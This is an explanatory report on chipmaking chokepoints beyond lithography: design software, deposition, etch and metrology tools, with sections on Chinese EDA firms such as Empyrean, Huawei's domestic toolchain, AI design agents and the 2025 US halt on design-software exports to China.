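# Chipmaking chokepoints beyond lithography: design software, deposition, etch and metrology tools

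## How chips are designed and made, and where supply is concentrated

An advanced computer chip is a piece of silicon, often no bigger than a postage stamp, that holds tens of billions of transistors, the electrical switches it computes with. No company makes one by itself. A firm such as Nvidia designs the chip with software from one of a few suppliers, and a chip factory, or fab, makes it with machines from a few others. Some of these inputs are chokepoints, meaning that buyers cannot do without them and very few suppliers, in very few countries, can provide them. The best known is lithography, which prints circuit patterns with light. The Dutch company ASML has no rival in lithography at the leading edge. Advanced chips depend just as much on design software and on the machines that add, remove and measure material. American and Japanese firms supply most of these, and the United States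 has repeatedly restricted their sale to China.

### From design files to finished wafer

*The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides chip design into four stages. In specification, engineers decide how the chip should operate in the system around it. In logic design, they draw up a schematic of connected components. In physical design, they turn the schematic into a layout with a place for every transistor and wire. In verification, they check that a chip built to that layout will work. Engineers did all this drawing by hand until the 1970s. A chip for training AI models has billions of transistors, too many to draw by hand, so engineers now rely on electronic design automation (EDA) software at every stage. They also save work by licensing core IP, ready-made blocks of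 circuitry from firms such as Britain's Arm.

The result is a set of files that describe the shapes in each layer of the chip. A mask maker writes each layer's pattern onto a photomask, a plate that the fab uses as a stencil.

The fab begins with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon with room for dozens of large chips. It first forms the transistors, in and on the silicon, and then builds up the metal wiring that connects them. Both jobs repeat the same cycle. A deposition tool coats the wafer with a thin film. Another machine, the coater/developer, spreads a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist over the film. The lithography scanner projects the mask's pattern onto the photoresist, and the light changes its chemistry so the coater/developer can wash parts of it away. An etch tool then removes the film where the photoresist no longer protects it, usually with a plasma. Other machines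 strip off the leftover photoresist and clean the wafer.

At some steps, the fab implants atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts, and does no etching. Periodically, a polishing machine flattens the surface, in a step called chemical mechanical planarization (CMP), because the next layer needs a level base. Throughout the process, metrology and inspection tools measure the features and detect defects.

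A chip can have dozens of layers, so making one takes many steps. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, puts the total at hundreds of steps on dozens of distinct machines in *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*. Khan and colleagues give a figure of more than 1,000 steps for the whole process through delivery to the customer, with 70 or more border crossings. After the last layer is finished, other machines cut the wafer into chips, test them and package them.

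A wafer has to go through every step in order. A fab with many lithography scanners but no etch tools can't make chips, and one with too few etch tools can make only as many wafers as those tools can handle. This is why machines little known outside the industry can matter as much as scanners.

### Nodes, transistors and light

The industry groups its manufacturing processes into generations, or nodes, named by lengths such as 28 nm, 7 nm and 2 nm. The length once described a real feature of the transistor, but it no longer measures any one thing, and a smaller number now just means a newer and denser process. A transistor has a channel through which current flows and a gate that switches the current on and off. In older chips, the gate lay flat on top of the channel. As channels shrank, current leaked past the gate, so chipmakers developed the FinFET, in which the channel is a thin upright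 fin with the gate wrapped around three of its sides. The newer gate-all-around transistor has a stack of thin silicon sheets with gate material on all four sides of each. To make one, a fab deposits alternating sheets of silicon and silicon-germanium, etches the silicon-germanium away and fills the gaps almost atom by atom. These steps are demanding for deposition and etch tools and have little to do with the lithography scanner. Chipmakers are now taking this design into high-volume production at 2 nm, and SEMI (2026), the equipment industry's trade association, links the move to rising tool sales.

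A scanner's light and optics determine how fine a pattern it can print. The smallest half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) is k₁λ/NA, where λ is the wavelength, NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k₁ cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use 193 nm light and keep a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises NA to 1.35 and gives a limit of about 36 nm. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5 nm light and usually have an NA of 0.33, which gives a limit of about 10 nm. A fab without EUV can still print finer lines than the DUV limit allows by multipatterning, which uses repeated deposition and etch steps. Lin, in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, cites SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, which reportedly used DUV scanners to make 7 nm chips for Huawei's phones. Multipatterning adds steps and cost,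 and it makes the fab more dependent on its deposition and etch tools.

### The suppliers

Eight companies come up again and again in this trade. Three sell design software and five sell machines.

| Company | Based in | Main products |
|---|---|---|
| Synopsys | Sunnyvale, California | Design software; core IP |
| Cadence | San Jose, California | Design software; core IP |
| Siemens EDA | Wilsonville, Oregon (parent company in Munich, Germany) | Design software, especially for checking finished layouts |
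| Applied Materials | Santa Clara, California | Deposition, etch, ion implantation, heat treatment, polishing, some inspection |
| Lam Research | Fremont, California | Etch, deposition, cleaning |
| Tokyo Electron | Tokyo, Japan | Coater/developers, etch, deposition, cleaning, wafer probers |
| KLA | Milpitas, California | Metrology and inspection |
| ASML | Veldhoven, Netherlands | DUV and EUV lithography scanners |

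According to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*, the world spent $136.2 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, 13% more than the year before. ASML took $27.5 billion of that, about a fifth. The total includes machines for testing finished chips. Other counts cover different equipment, so figures from different sources may not be directly comparable. SEMI's figure for wafer fabrication equipment alone was $116.9 billion in 2025, while Yole Group's *Status of the Wafer Fab Equipment Industry 2026* (2026) gives $129 billion.

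All the counts show the market growing fast, mostly because of AI. In October 2026, KLA estimated that spending on wafer equipment would be in the mid-$150 billions for 2026 and above $200 billion for 2027 (EconoTimes, *KLA's 2027 Outlook Places the Wafer-Equipment Market Above $200 Billion*, 2026), and Lam Research gave the same figures. Toolmakers have an incentive to be optimistic, and SEMI forecast in July that the market would not reach $200 billion until 2028. But later data have supported the toolmakers' higher estimates. SEMI (2026) reported in December that equipment billings in the third quarter of 2026 were 45% higher than a year earlier, compared with the 23% growth it had forecast for the full year.

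Yole Group's 2024 figures, reported in DQIndia's *WFE market to hit $184 billion by 2030 for equipment and services*, give the best available rough breakdown of the wafer fabrication equipment (WFE) market by type of tool. Patterning was the largest category, with 26% of the market. It includes coater/developers and mask-writing machines as well as scanners. Deposition had more than 20%, as did etch and cleaning combined. Metrology and inspection, polishing, wafer bonding and factory automation shared the rest, at most about a third. Lithography is therefore the largest equipment expense for fabs, but roughly three-quarters of the spending goes to other tools.

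ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA together held almost 70% of the chipmaking equipment market in 2024. Companies headquartered in the United States made 40% of shipments by value, while those headquartered in Japan and those in Europe and its neighbors made about a quarter each. But only 12% of production took place in the United States, partly because American firms build many of their tools in Southeast Asia. Most market shares in this field, including nearly all of those below, are based on company headquarters, so they indicate which government a company answers to first but don't reliably show where a shipment would have to be stopped.

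Concentration is higher within particular types of tool. In CSET's analysis of 2024 sales, American firms had 61% of the deposition market and 59% of dry etch, Japanese firms had another 29% of dry etch, and Dutch firms had 79% of lithography. In some niches, one firm makes nearly all the sales. Tokyo Electron sold 91% of the world's coater/developers in 2025, according to the equity research firm Envalith, and EUV scanners are of no use without one. Buyers are concentrated too. Yole Group estimates that mainland China accounted for 34.5% of demand for wafer fabrication equipment in 2025, so a supplier country that cuts China off also gives up a lot of its own firms' sales.

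### What makes an input a chokepoint

Whether a government could use one of these inputs as a chokepoint depends mostly on four factors, not on market share alone: how concentrated supply is, whether buyers can do without the input, how hard it is to copy, and how quickly a cut-off would hurt buyers.

Concentration is the easiest to measure. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at CSET, runs an online map of the chip industry called the Supply Chain Explorer. According to the observatory's *Documentation*, the map gives its darkest shade to inputs for which firms from a single country hold more than 75% of the market, and a lighter one where it takes two or three countries to reach 75%. The rule is sensible, but it depends on deciding which country a firm belongs to. Khan and colleagues give the United States 96% of design software and Europe 0%, which is only possible if Siemens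 EDA counts as American despite its German parent. Lin gives the United States 90% of rapid thermal processing tools, which heat wafers for very short times, and includes Mattson in that share. Mattson is based in the United States, but a Chinese state-backed company bought it in 2016.

The 75% threshold can also miss markets that two countries dominate together. In Lin's figures, Japan had 60% of the market for dielectric etch tools, which cut through insulating films, and the United States had 36%. Neither passed the threshold, but together they had nearly the whole market, and both would have to restrict sales to cut off supply.

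How much buyers spend on an input has little to do with whether they can do without it. Khan and colleagues estimate that design (EDA) software contributed 1.5% of the value of the chip supply chain in 2019 and fab tools 14.9%, yet designers can't produce a chip design for the fab without EDA software. How essential a tool is also depends on the node. Atomic layer deposition, the slowest and most precise way of adding a film, is critical for the most advanced chips, but many older chips are made without it. EUV is indispensable for making the newest chips in quantity, but SMIC could reach 7 nm without it by a more expensive route.

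The difficulty of copying is where a high market share misleads most. Japanese firms had 88% of the market for wafer handlers, the equipment that moves wafers around, in the data that Lin used. American firms had 84% of the market for conductor etch tools, which carve silicon and metal. On the Explorer's map the two look the same. But the Explorer describes wafer handlers as relatively uncomplicated, and firms in the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China make them as well. If Japan stopped selling, those firms could probably expand, and buyers would have a bad year or so. Conductor etch is a different matter, since advanced chips need dry etching for their finest features and few firms can do it well enough. (Lin dates these figures to about 2021. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors*, which announced the switch to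 2024 data, says the old figures were from 2019. The contrast between the tools does not depend on which is right.)

Polishing tools fall in between. Every advanced chip needs them, and American firms still had 60% of the market in 2024. But CSET rates them as less complex than other fab tools, and a Chinese supplier has already gained a foothold. EUV is at the far end. ASML is the only company that sells it and, according to IAPS, needed 17 years and €6 billion of research to bring it to market.

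Lin doubts that the United States can monopolize chip design for long, because firms in China, Taiwan, South Korea and several European countries also design chips, and because software is easier to transfer than a machine. The ease of transfer does weaken software as a chokepoint, but the existence of foreign design firms is a less convincing argument. If those firms use American design software, their success shows how widely available it is, and only a cut-off would show whether they can work without it.

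Market data also do not show how quickly a cut-off would take effect. Khan and colleagues define chokepoints as items that advanced chip production needs, that only the United States and its allies make, and in which China has little or no capability. This definition also leaves out speed, which makes a large difference. When a supplier country bans sales of new machines, the ones already in the fab keep running, so the ban limits expansion first and may not reduce this year's output. A ban on spare parts and servicing affects current production. For software, the speed depends largely on when licenses expire and whether the user can keep working with the old version. A slow cut-off can still do great harm if the input is very hard to copy, but it gives the buyer time to stockpile, find other sellers and pay domestic firms to try to make a substitute.

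## Chip design software: how it works and who can replace it

Although design software is among the easiest of these inputs to copy, since a set of tools fits on a portable drive, it is among the hardest to write. China has a large chip design industry but still buys most of its design software from three foreign firms. Following one chip through the programs helps explain why.

### From code to layout

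EDA software is a chain of programs, each working on files from the one before. For a digital chip such as an AI processor, the chain starts from a specification of the number of arithmetic units, the amount of memory and the clock speed. Engineers turn this into hardware description code, which looks like an ordinary computer program but describes circuits that all operate at once. The code defines registers, which hold values between ticks of the chip's clock, and the logic that computes each register's next value.

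Functional verification comes next and continues until the end of the project. A simulator takes the code and a set of test inputs and computes what the circuit would do at each clock tick, and engineers compare the results with the specification. Simulating billions of transistors in software is very slow, so design teams also load the code into emulators, cabinets of reprogrammable hardware that behave like the finished chip and run far faster than a simulation. Verification often takes more engineering time than design.

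Logic synthesis turns the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Besides the code, the tool needs a set of targets, such as the clock speed, and a library of the gates available in the chosen manufacturing process, with their sizes, speeds and power use. A vast number of netlists would do the same job, and the tool searches for one that is small and fast and uses little power. A mediocre tool usually still produces a working chip, but the chip is bigger and slower.

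Placement and routing software turns the netlist into a layout by giving every gate a position on the silicon and every connection a path through the layers of metal wiring above. This is a huge search problem because moving a gate closer to one neighbor moves it away from others, and wires that crowd into the same area have to detour.

Engineers can't find out how fast the chip will really be until it has been laid out. An extraction tool uses the layout to calculate the resistance and capacitance of each wire, which determine how long a signal needs to cross it. A timing tool combines these values with the gate delays and lists every path that is too slow or too fast. A power tool estimates how much current each region draws and whether the voltage sags anywhere. When a path fails, the engineers go back to placement and routing, or sometimes to the code, and may repeat this loop many times.

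Two physical checks follow. A design rule check compares the layout with the fab's rules, such as the minimum gap between wires, and lists any violations. A second check reconstructs the circuit from the shapes in the layout and reports any difference from the netlist.

The last stage is sign-off, when the team reruns the timing, power and physical checks with tools and settings that the fab accepts. If the design passes, the team sends the layout files for mask making, a step called tape-out. After that, correcting a mistake usually means paying for new masks.

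### Why a wrong model ruins a chip

Suppose a chip runs at 2 GHz, so its clock ticks every 500 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). On one path, the first register takes 50 ps to output its value, the gates take 300 ps and the wires 100 ps. The receiving register needs the value to be steady for 30 ps before the next tick. That adds up to 480 ps, so the path passes with 20 ps to spare.

Suppose the extraction tool underestimated the wire delay, which is really 130 ps. The total is then 510 ps, so the value arrives too late and the chip computes the wrong answer. The owner can fix this by slowing the clock to about 1.96 GHz, which leaves the chip slightly slower than planned.

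A signal that arrives too early does more harm, because it overwrites the old value before the receiving register has stored it. The signal's travel time must be at least the register's hold time plus any lag of the receiving clock behind the sending one. For example, a short path with a travel time of 60 ps, a hold time of 30 ps and a predicted lag of 20 ps passes by 10 ps. If the lag is really 40 ps, the path fails, and changing the clock speed won't fix it because the requirement doesn't depend on the clock period. A large chip has many millions of paths, and a model that is wrong by a few percent is wrong about all of them.

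### Why three firms keep the market

The market research firm TrendForce put Synopsys at 31% of the world market in 2024, Cadence at 30% and Siemens EDA at 13%. In China the three had more than 70% combined, according to Xinhua, the state news agency, in April 2025. CSET's older figure of 96% for American firms probably also counts smaller suppliers. The largest Chinese supplier, Empyrean Technology, ranks sixth in the world with about 1.5%, according to 中财网's *华大九天三重驱动突破成长瓶颈 EDA国产替代加速* (2026), a digest of broker research for Chinese investors. Empyrean's 2025 revenue was 1.325 billion yuan (about $200 million at late-2026 exchange rates). Synopsys and Cadence each took in more than $5 billion, though their totals include circuit blocks and other products.

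Much of this concentration stems from how software firms get the numbers used in the timing example. The fab measures real transistors and wires and packages the results into a process design kit, the files that describe its manufacturing process to the design software. The kit holds the transistor models, the layout rules and the data for extraction. A leading fab such as TSMC starts writing the kit while the process is still in development, and it works with the big software firms from the start because new transistor shapes require new software features as well as new data. A newcomer outside this work gets the data late, or in a format that suits a competitor's program.

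Fabs also certify particular tools for sign-off at each node. A designer who signs off with an uncertified tool risks getting results that differ from the fab's. Certification depends on a record of working chips, so software vendors that already have customers find it easier to win more.

Core IP blocks also make Synopsys and Cadence software harder to replace. The two companies sell these ready-made circuits for standard jobs, such as connecting a processor to its memory, and have already tested them in silicon on a given fab's process. A designer who replaces the software but has no substitute for the blocks must design and verify a lot of extra circuitry. The tools also contain decades of small corrections, many made after a customer's chip failed, that competitors won't find in the published algorithms.

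Buyers also have to consider the cost of a failed design, which for a large chip at an advanced node could plausibly be $100 million in masks, engineering time and lost sales. At that cost, a tool that raises the risk of failure by three percentage points costs its user an average of $3 million per design, even if the tool itself is free. Design software is such a small part of a chip's cost that few buyers would take that risk to save on license fees.

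But a Chinese designer who expects to lose access to the American tool has a reason to train on a domestic one now, report its errors and accept a slower chip. So each threat to withhold the American software helps Chinese toolmakers get what they lack most, which is demanding customers.

### What a supplier can withhold

EDA firms mostly rent out their software, commonly for two or three years at a time. The customer installs it on its own computers and runs it with a license key, a small file with an expiry date. If a government orders a supplier to stop, the supplier can refuse new keys the same day. It can also stop sending updates, close its support line and drop out of joint work on new process design kits. But it has no practical way to take back copies already installed, which will normally run until their keys expire. A short halt, like the American one of 2025, ends before most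 keys expire.

Customers can also crack the software's license keys. This is risky for a company that sells abroad, because the software firm can sue it in foreign courts. A company already on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organizations to which exports need a license, has less to lose. Huawei has been on that list since 2019 and has kept designing advanced chips, including its 7 nm phone chips, despite losing its regular supply of American design software. Outsiders can't tell how much of that work Huawei did with old copies of American software and how much with Chinese or in-house tools.

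How much a frozen copy hurts depends on how fast the fab's process changes. A tool that handled a 7 nm process well in 2024 will handle the same process just as well in 2028. When the fab moves to a new type of transistor, or starts stacking circuits, the old copy lacks the features and the models for it. Chinese fabs without EUV scanners are changing their processes more slowly than TSMC, so their customers can live with old software for longer. That is an odd interaction between two export controls: the restriction on lithography makes the one on software weaker. (It also means that fewer Chinese designers would benefit from the newest software if they had it.)

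A supplier country can get faster results by restricting the fab than by restricting design software. A Chinese company that designs a chip for TSMC needs TSMC's process design kit, design tools certified by TSMC, and TSMC's agreement to make the chip. Getting around the need for that agreement is much harder than cracking a software license key.

### Empyrean and its gaps

Empyrean's tools cover the design of analog circuits, memory, radio-frequency chips and flat-panel displays from end to end (张, 2026, *重磅收购！芯片EDA龙头华大九天，拟出资不超2.2亿元控股“专精特新中小企业”奇捷科技*). For digital circuits, which make up most of an AI processor, the company has individual tools and has been trying to complete the set. According to the broker research behind the 1.5% figure, it covers 80% of the digital flow. That percentage counts types of tool and doesn't measure their quality, and a flow without a competitive router won't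 produce a competitive chip, however good the other tools are.

In autumn 2026 Empyrean set about buying what it lacked.

| Disclosed in 2026 | Company | Empyrean's holding after the deal | Price | Gap to fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Xinxingji (芯行纪) | 6.90% | 149 million yuan | Placement and routing |
| October 13 | Yake Hongyu (亚科鸿禹) | 15.72% | 150 million yuan, plus a 7.78% stake in another firm, S2C | Hardware emulation for verification |
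| November 1 | Easy-Logic (奇捷科技) | 73.87% | 219 million yuan | Logic optimization |

Only the November deal gives Empyrean control of a company, and the parties had not yet signed it when it was disclosed, according to Empyrean's (华大九天) filing, *关于对外投资暨收购奇捷科技（深圳）有限公司控制权的公告* (2026). The cash in all three deals totals 518 million yuan, or about $78 million, less than 2% of the annual revenue of either Synopsys or Cadence. That is probably too little to buy a tool chain equal to theirs, since otherwise someone would have done it already.

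Empyrean's deals are more useful as a guide to the weak points in Chinese design software, which it knows better than any other firm. Placement and routing looks like the weakest area. *瞄准布局布线环节 国产EDA龙头华大九天1.49亿元参股芯行纪* (陈, 2026) reports that Empyrean conceded in its October filing that Chinese suppliers now have tools in this area but still trail the international level. Xinxingji sells what it calls China's first fully self-developed digital placement and routing tool, which well-known Chinese chip designers have tested and approved. But Xinxingji loses money, and Empyrean has held 7.13% of a second routing firm since 2023 without closing the gap. In 中财网's *华大九天参股芯行纪 补齐布线EDA卡点加速国产替代* (2026), brokers who recommend Empyrean's stock also say that few Chinese designers use domestic routing tools and that the technical gap is clear. This is fairly strong evidence, since both Empyrean and the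 brokers have reasons to play the problem down.

In verification, the missing tool is the emulator. Empyrean is investing in Yake Hongyu to enable its merger with S2C, with the stated aim of fixing a weakness in hardware-accelerated simulation, according to 每日经济新闻's *华大九天：拟以1.5亿元及所持思尔芯7.78%股权增资亚科鸿禹* (2026). Designers without an emulator can run slower simulations instead, so the gap doesn't block a project, but it adds months or leaves more bugs undiscovered.

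Easy-Logic's main product handles late repairs, a narrower job than the phrase "logic optimization" suggests. When engineers find a fault in a nearly finished design, the tool works out a quick correction to the logic, so they don't have to start again from synthesis. 证券时报网's *301269，宣布重要收购！* (2026) reports that it supports processes as advanced as 5 nm and has close to a hundred commercial customers. It does not replace a full synthesis tool, and it probably runs alongside American software at many of those customers.

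Physical checking has fewer technical problems. Empyrean has a checking platform called Argus, with a new version for stacked chips. The difficulty is that fabs have long written their rule files for the established tools, though a Chinese fab can decide to write them for Argus as well. According to 中财网's *华大九天AI+EDA双轮驱动 逻辑优化短板将补齐* (2026), Empyrean also builds process design kits and extracts transistor models for fabs as a paid service. This work puts it in a good position to persuade fabs to support Argus, and gives it some of the access to factory data that Synopsys and Cadence have at TSMC.

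Empyrean's revenue rose 19% year on year to 960 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026. It reported a profit of 27 million yuan, but that included 53 million in government subsidies, and without one-off items it lost 31 million. In the first half it spent 411 million yuan on EDA research, almost three-quarters of its revenue. 张 reports that growth in those six months came mainly from technical services. If Chinese designers were abandoning American tools in large numbers, software sales should have been the main source of growth instead.

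Chinese tools may also find buyers abroad. South Korean firms, for example, could gain a cheaper option (Li, 2026, *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools*). A second seller matters to a supplier country that hopes to influence third countries as well as China, even if that seller's tools are only good enough for older chips.

### Huawei's tool chain and the turn to stacked chips

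Even with a tool for each stage, a design flow works only if files and assumptions match from one program to the next. He Qing, chair of Phlexing, a Hangzhou EDA firm that has worked with Huawei for several years, reported progress on this problem at a Huawei forum in Beijing on November 24, 2026. According to TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026), Huawei had connected Phlexing's software with other Chinese tools and tried the chain on an actual chip project, which He Qing called the industry's first successful integration of a domestic EDA tool chain.

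He named two of the tools. GloryEX extracts the resistance and capacitance of the wires, the kind of values that went wrong in the timing example. GloryBolt checks that the power network can supply the chip reliably. Both are serious tools, but they cover only extraction and power analysis. The published accounts of the talk do not identify the node or the programs that did synthesis, placement and routing. They also leave open whether a fab has made the chip and whether it worked, which is the most important test. The supplier making the claim has products to sell and was speaking at its partner's event.

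凤凰网科技's *华为与行芯科技韬EDA工具链亮相，已完成芯片项目串联验证* (2026), which calls the toolchain Tau EDA, reports that Huawei and Phlexing began developing process design kits together in 2024. They added 27 new product features in 2025 and 37 in 2026, and plan another 30 in 2027. The American firms built their position with TSMC in the same way, by correcting models and tools together over years, but Huawei and Phlexing have been doing this for only about two years.

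The name refers to Huawei's Tau Scaling Law, a plan the company presented in May 2026 for improving chips without the best lithography. Huawei wants to shorten the time signals take to travel instead of shrinking transistors. One way is to fold a flat circuit into stacked layers, so that parts that were far apart end up on top of each other. The company aims to match 1.4 nm chips by 2031. A folded design needs software that can place gates in three dimensions and check heat, timing and power across the layers together.

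Chinese EDA firms have backed the plan with new software. In September UniVista launched a tool for laying out folded and stacked chips on Chinese advanced processes. According to the company's announcement in 快科技's *国产EDA再突破！国内首款三维芯片物理设计工具发布* (2026), it is the first such tool in China and can handle chips with a billion gates. A month later another firm, Xpeedic, added a process design kit for three-dimensional chips to its software, according to 界面新闻's *芯和半导体发布EDA2027版本，AI for EDA走向平台化* (2026). Some brokers conclude that Empyrean now starts from the same position as the large international firms.

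This argument has some merit, because experience with old kinds of design counts for less in a new kind, and American suppliers would be left out if Huawei, a Chinese fab and Chinese software firms defined the process together. But each layer of a folded design still needs synthesis, routing and timing, and the layers now interact. Huang Yu, Huawei's chief scientist for EDA, told a trade fair in October that design tools are the plan's biggest challenge, ahead of manufacturing, according to 东方财富网's *华为黄宇：韬定律最大挑战在于EDA工具* (2026). His assessment deserves more weight than the brokers' because he has to make the tools work. Independent analysts are also cautious. Cao (2026), in *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?*, reports their view that local firms have a lot of difficult work to do before they can break the American hold on the market.

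On this evidence, a complete cut-off would badly hurt Chinese designers of leading digital chips, mostly through worse routing and weaker sign-off. It would hurt designers of analog and display chips much less. Chinese firms could probably still complete digital designs for domestic fabs by combining old copies of American software with new Chinese tools, but the chips would be larger, slower and later than without a cut-off, and more of them would fail.

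### Do AI agents help the challengers or the incumbents?

AI agents are starting to do chip designers' work. In September 2026, Synopsys and OpenAI announced GPT-Synopsys, a model that operates Synopsys's design tools (Synopsys, 2026). According to 杨 (2026), an engineer sets a goal, and agents run the tools, interpret the output, change the design and try again until they have a checked result for the engineer to review. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects the model to cut weeks or months from a project.

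Under the deal, OpenAI pays Synopsys to train the model on its tools, and the two share the revenue when customers use it. Everything the model produces must still pass sign-off in Synopsys's conventional software, which Sassine Ghazi, the company's chief executive, calls the "ground truth" (林 (2026), in *AI加速晶片開發*). 电子创新网's *AI正在重写EDA* (2026) argues that the easier it becomes to generate designs, the more a designer needs a trustworthy way to reject bad ones. Agents will also run the tools far more often than people do. Synopsys's shares rose as much as 7% on the news, so investors seem to expect agents to bring it more business.

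Chinese firms are building agents too. Empyrean reported in September that agents had cut one design task from four weeks to one, according to PurePC's *Chiński gigant EDA stawia na agentową AI* (2026). In December it announced a partnership with an unnamed leading Chinese AI developer, according to 东方财富网's *华大九天与国产头部大模型企业开展“AI+EDA”战略合作* (2026). One task chosen by the seller is weak evidence of how much time agents would save on a whole project. If agents save similar amounts of time with Chinese and foreign tools, the gap between the tools will stay about the same.

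Agents that write the design tools could change more. Empyrean had 1,128 research and technical staff in mid-2026 to cover a range of products that took Synopsys and Cadence decades to develop. Agents help most where programmers are the bottleneck, which is more true of Empyrean than of the two American companies. Old copies of American tools would also help. A Chinese team can run the same design through its own router and an installed American one, have agents study each difference, and repeat this thousands of times. License terms generally forbid using a tool to build a rival, but a company that has already lost its license has little reason to comply.

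This method can teach a new tool to match the old copy only on processes that the old copy knows. It cannot supply measurements from a fab's next process or get TSMC to certify the tool. Chinese software firms, however, can get measurements from Chinese fabs, and those fabs can certify any tool they choose. So AI will probably shorten the catch-up most for chips that China makes at home, which are also the ones an export control on software targets. For chips made at TSMC, agents are more likely to strengthen the incumbents. There is little public evidence yet on how quickly any of this is happening. The clearest sign of Chinese catch-up would be a Chinese routing tool that wins customers from Synopsys or Cadence on merit.

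Agents may also make a cut-off take effect faster. GPT-Synopsys runs on OpenAI's infrastructure, so a supplier could end access in a day, and the customer would have no installed copy to fall back on. This would add little leverage over mainland China, where OpenAI does not offer its services. It could matter more for designers in other countries if they come to rely on hosted agents and stop maintaining their older ways of working.

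## The 2025 halt in US design software exports to China

In the early summer of 2025, the United States stopped the main suppliers of chip design software from selling to customers in China, then lifted the ban about six weeks later. Because the halt covered every customer in the country, it is the closest thing to a test of how much leverage the software gives the United States.

### Narrower limits before 2025

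Earlier US limits on design software applied to particular companies or particular kinds of chip. After adding Huawei to the Entity List, the Commerce Department added other Chinese chip firms. In August 2022 it began requiring a license for software designed for gate-all-around chips, the type that leading fabs now make at 2 nm. Chinese customers could still buy software for FinFET chips, the most advanced type that Chinese fabs could make.

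Synopsys kept selling Fusion Compiler, its main placement and routing program, in China and complied with the 2022 rule without needing a separate product. The program checks with Synopsys which functions are allowed, and in China it doesn't work on gate-all-around designs. Trey Campbell, the company's head of investor relations, described this method in the transcript *Synopsys at Bank of America Conference* (June 4, 2025).

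According to Campbell, Synopsys had already lost a lot of Chinese business because of rules on the chips themselves. Washington had restricted the performance of chips that Chinese designers could have made abroad, and in late 2024 it restricted the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Many Chinese AI chip projects no longer made sense, so their designers stopped buying circuit blocks and emulators. Synopsys's revenue in China had been growing by about 25% a year before the restrictions, but in the quarter that ended in April 2025 it was 28% lower than a year earlier. That fall came before the halt, so the halt does not account for all of the company's later weakness in China.

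### The letters of May 2025

On May 23, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, told Cadence that it needed a license to supply design software and technology in two categories, 3D991 and 3E991. The requirement applied whenever a party to the transaction was in China or was a Chinese "military end user" anywhere (Cadence, *Form 8-K*, 2025). Siemens received notice the same day (Hemmelgarn, *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn*, 2025). BIS used "is-informed" letters, which bind a named company without a published rule.

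Synopsys received its letter on May 29, according to Synopsys (2025), and the company gave the same date again in July. On May 28, after the Financial Times had reported a halt, chief executive Sassine Ghazi told analysts that no letter had arrived (Sophia, 2025, *Synopsys has not received BIS notice ordering sales halt to China*). These statements rule out the May 23 date given in some reports.

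The two broad categories cover software and know-how for electronics that fall below the thresholds for stricter control. Until then, American firms could generally supply both to civilian customers in China without a license. BIS justified the change by citing an "unacceptable risk" that the products would end up in Chinese military use, according to a passage of Cadence's first filing quoted by TheFly.

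The law firm Kirkland & Ellis called the approach novel in *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025). Campbell was surprised too. He said companies usually get four to twelve weeks to comment on a new restriction, which they use to work out which of their thousands of part numbers it covers. This time they had to ask their questions after the restriction was imposed. It was unclear, for example, whether an American multinational could still give the software to its Chinese employees.

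### How the companies stopped supplying China

Synopsys told its staff in China to halt sales and services and take no new orders until it had clarification, according to a Reuters report on an internal letter of May 30 (Taipei Times, 2025). It also blocked Chinese customers from its support website. The halt covered all customers in China, including the local staff of foreign companies.

The letters arrived at different times, which gave some customers a little time to react. By May 29, customers in mainland China could no longer download Cadence's software or Calibre, the Siemens program for checking layouts, but they could still download Synopsys's software, according to Caixin Global (2025). Anyone who had read the news the day before had a chance to download what they needed.

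Installed copies kept working during the halt, but without updates or bug fixes. Campbell said Synopsys issues license keys one year at a time, even within a longer contract. If the halt had lasted, each customer's software would therefore have stopped working on its next renewal date, within a year. Customers could also keep using circuit blocks they had already downloaded, but they couldn't download new ones.

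The Synopsys halt lasted 34 days. If renewal dates are spread evenly over the year, only about 9% of customers would have needed a new license key in that time. The rest lost support and access to new blocks, which can delay a chip that is close to tape-out but doesn't stop most design work. So the halt doesn't show how Chinese designers would cope after their keys expired, which is what a government would most want to know before relying on this chokepoint.

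On July 2, BIS withdrew the restrictions with immediate effect. Synopsys (2025) and Cadence announced that they were restoring access. Cadence warned investors that some customers might have found replacements in the meantime.

### What the halt cost the suppliers

The halt did Cadence little damage. China accounted for 9% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2025, down from 11% in the first, according to Cadence's *CDNS Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Two percentage points of second-quarter revenue is about $25 million. Some of this was only delayed, because the quarter ended two days before the halt did and Cadence had to leave paused Chinese orders out of its backlog. Total revenue still rose 20% from a year earlier. Cadence raised its forecast for 2025 and predicted that its sales in China would grow slightly that year, rather than stay flat as it had previously expected.

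Synopsys had a much worse quarter. On the day the letter arrived, it withdrew a forecast it had published less than 24 hours earlier. The forecast was for revenue of $1.76 billion to $1.79 billion in the quarter to July, according to Hart (2025), in *Synopsys Scraps Outlook on Chinese Export Restrictions*. Actual revenue was $1.74 billion, including two weeks of sales from Ansys, an engineering software firm Synopsys bought in July, so the shortfall in the older business was probably larger. Revenue from circuit blocks fell 8%.

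Ghazi named the halt as one of three causes, along with trouble at a major foundry customer and the company's mistakes in choosing which blocks to develop. He told analysts in the September earnings call (Synopsys, 2025) that the effect had lasted well beyond the six weeks. Chinese customers were asking whether to sign multi-year contracts and whether they could finish a chip once they had started it.

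The halt alone can't explain Synopsys's decline, because Cadence's revenue from circuit blocks grew more than 25% in a quarter that included all but the last two days of the halt. Ghazi also had an obvious reason to blame the government for a bad quarter. But the doubts he described are plausible, because a large chip takes a year or more to design, and a customer who has been cut off once without warning has good reason to plan for it to happen again.

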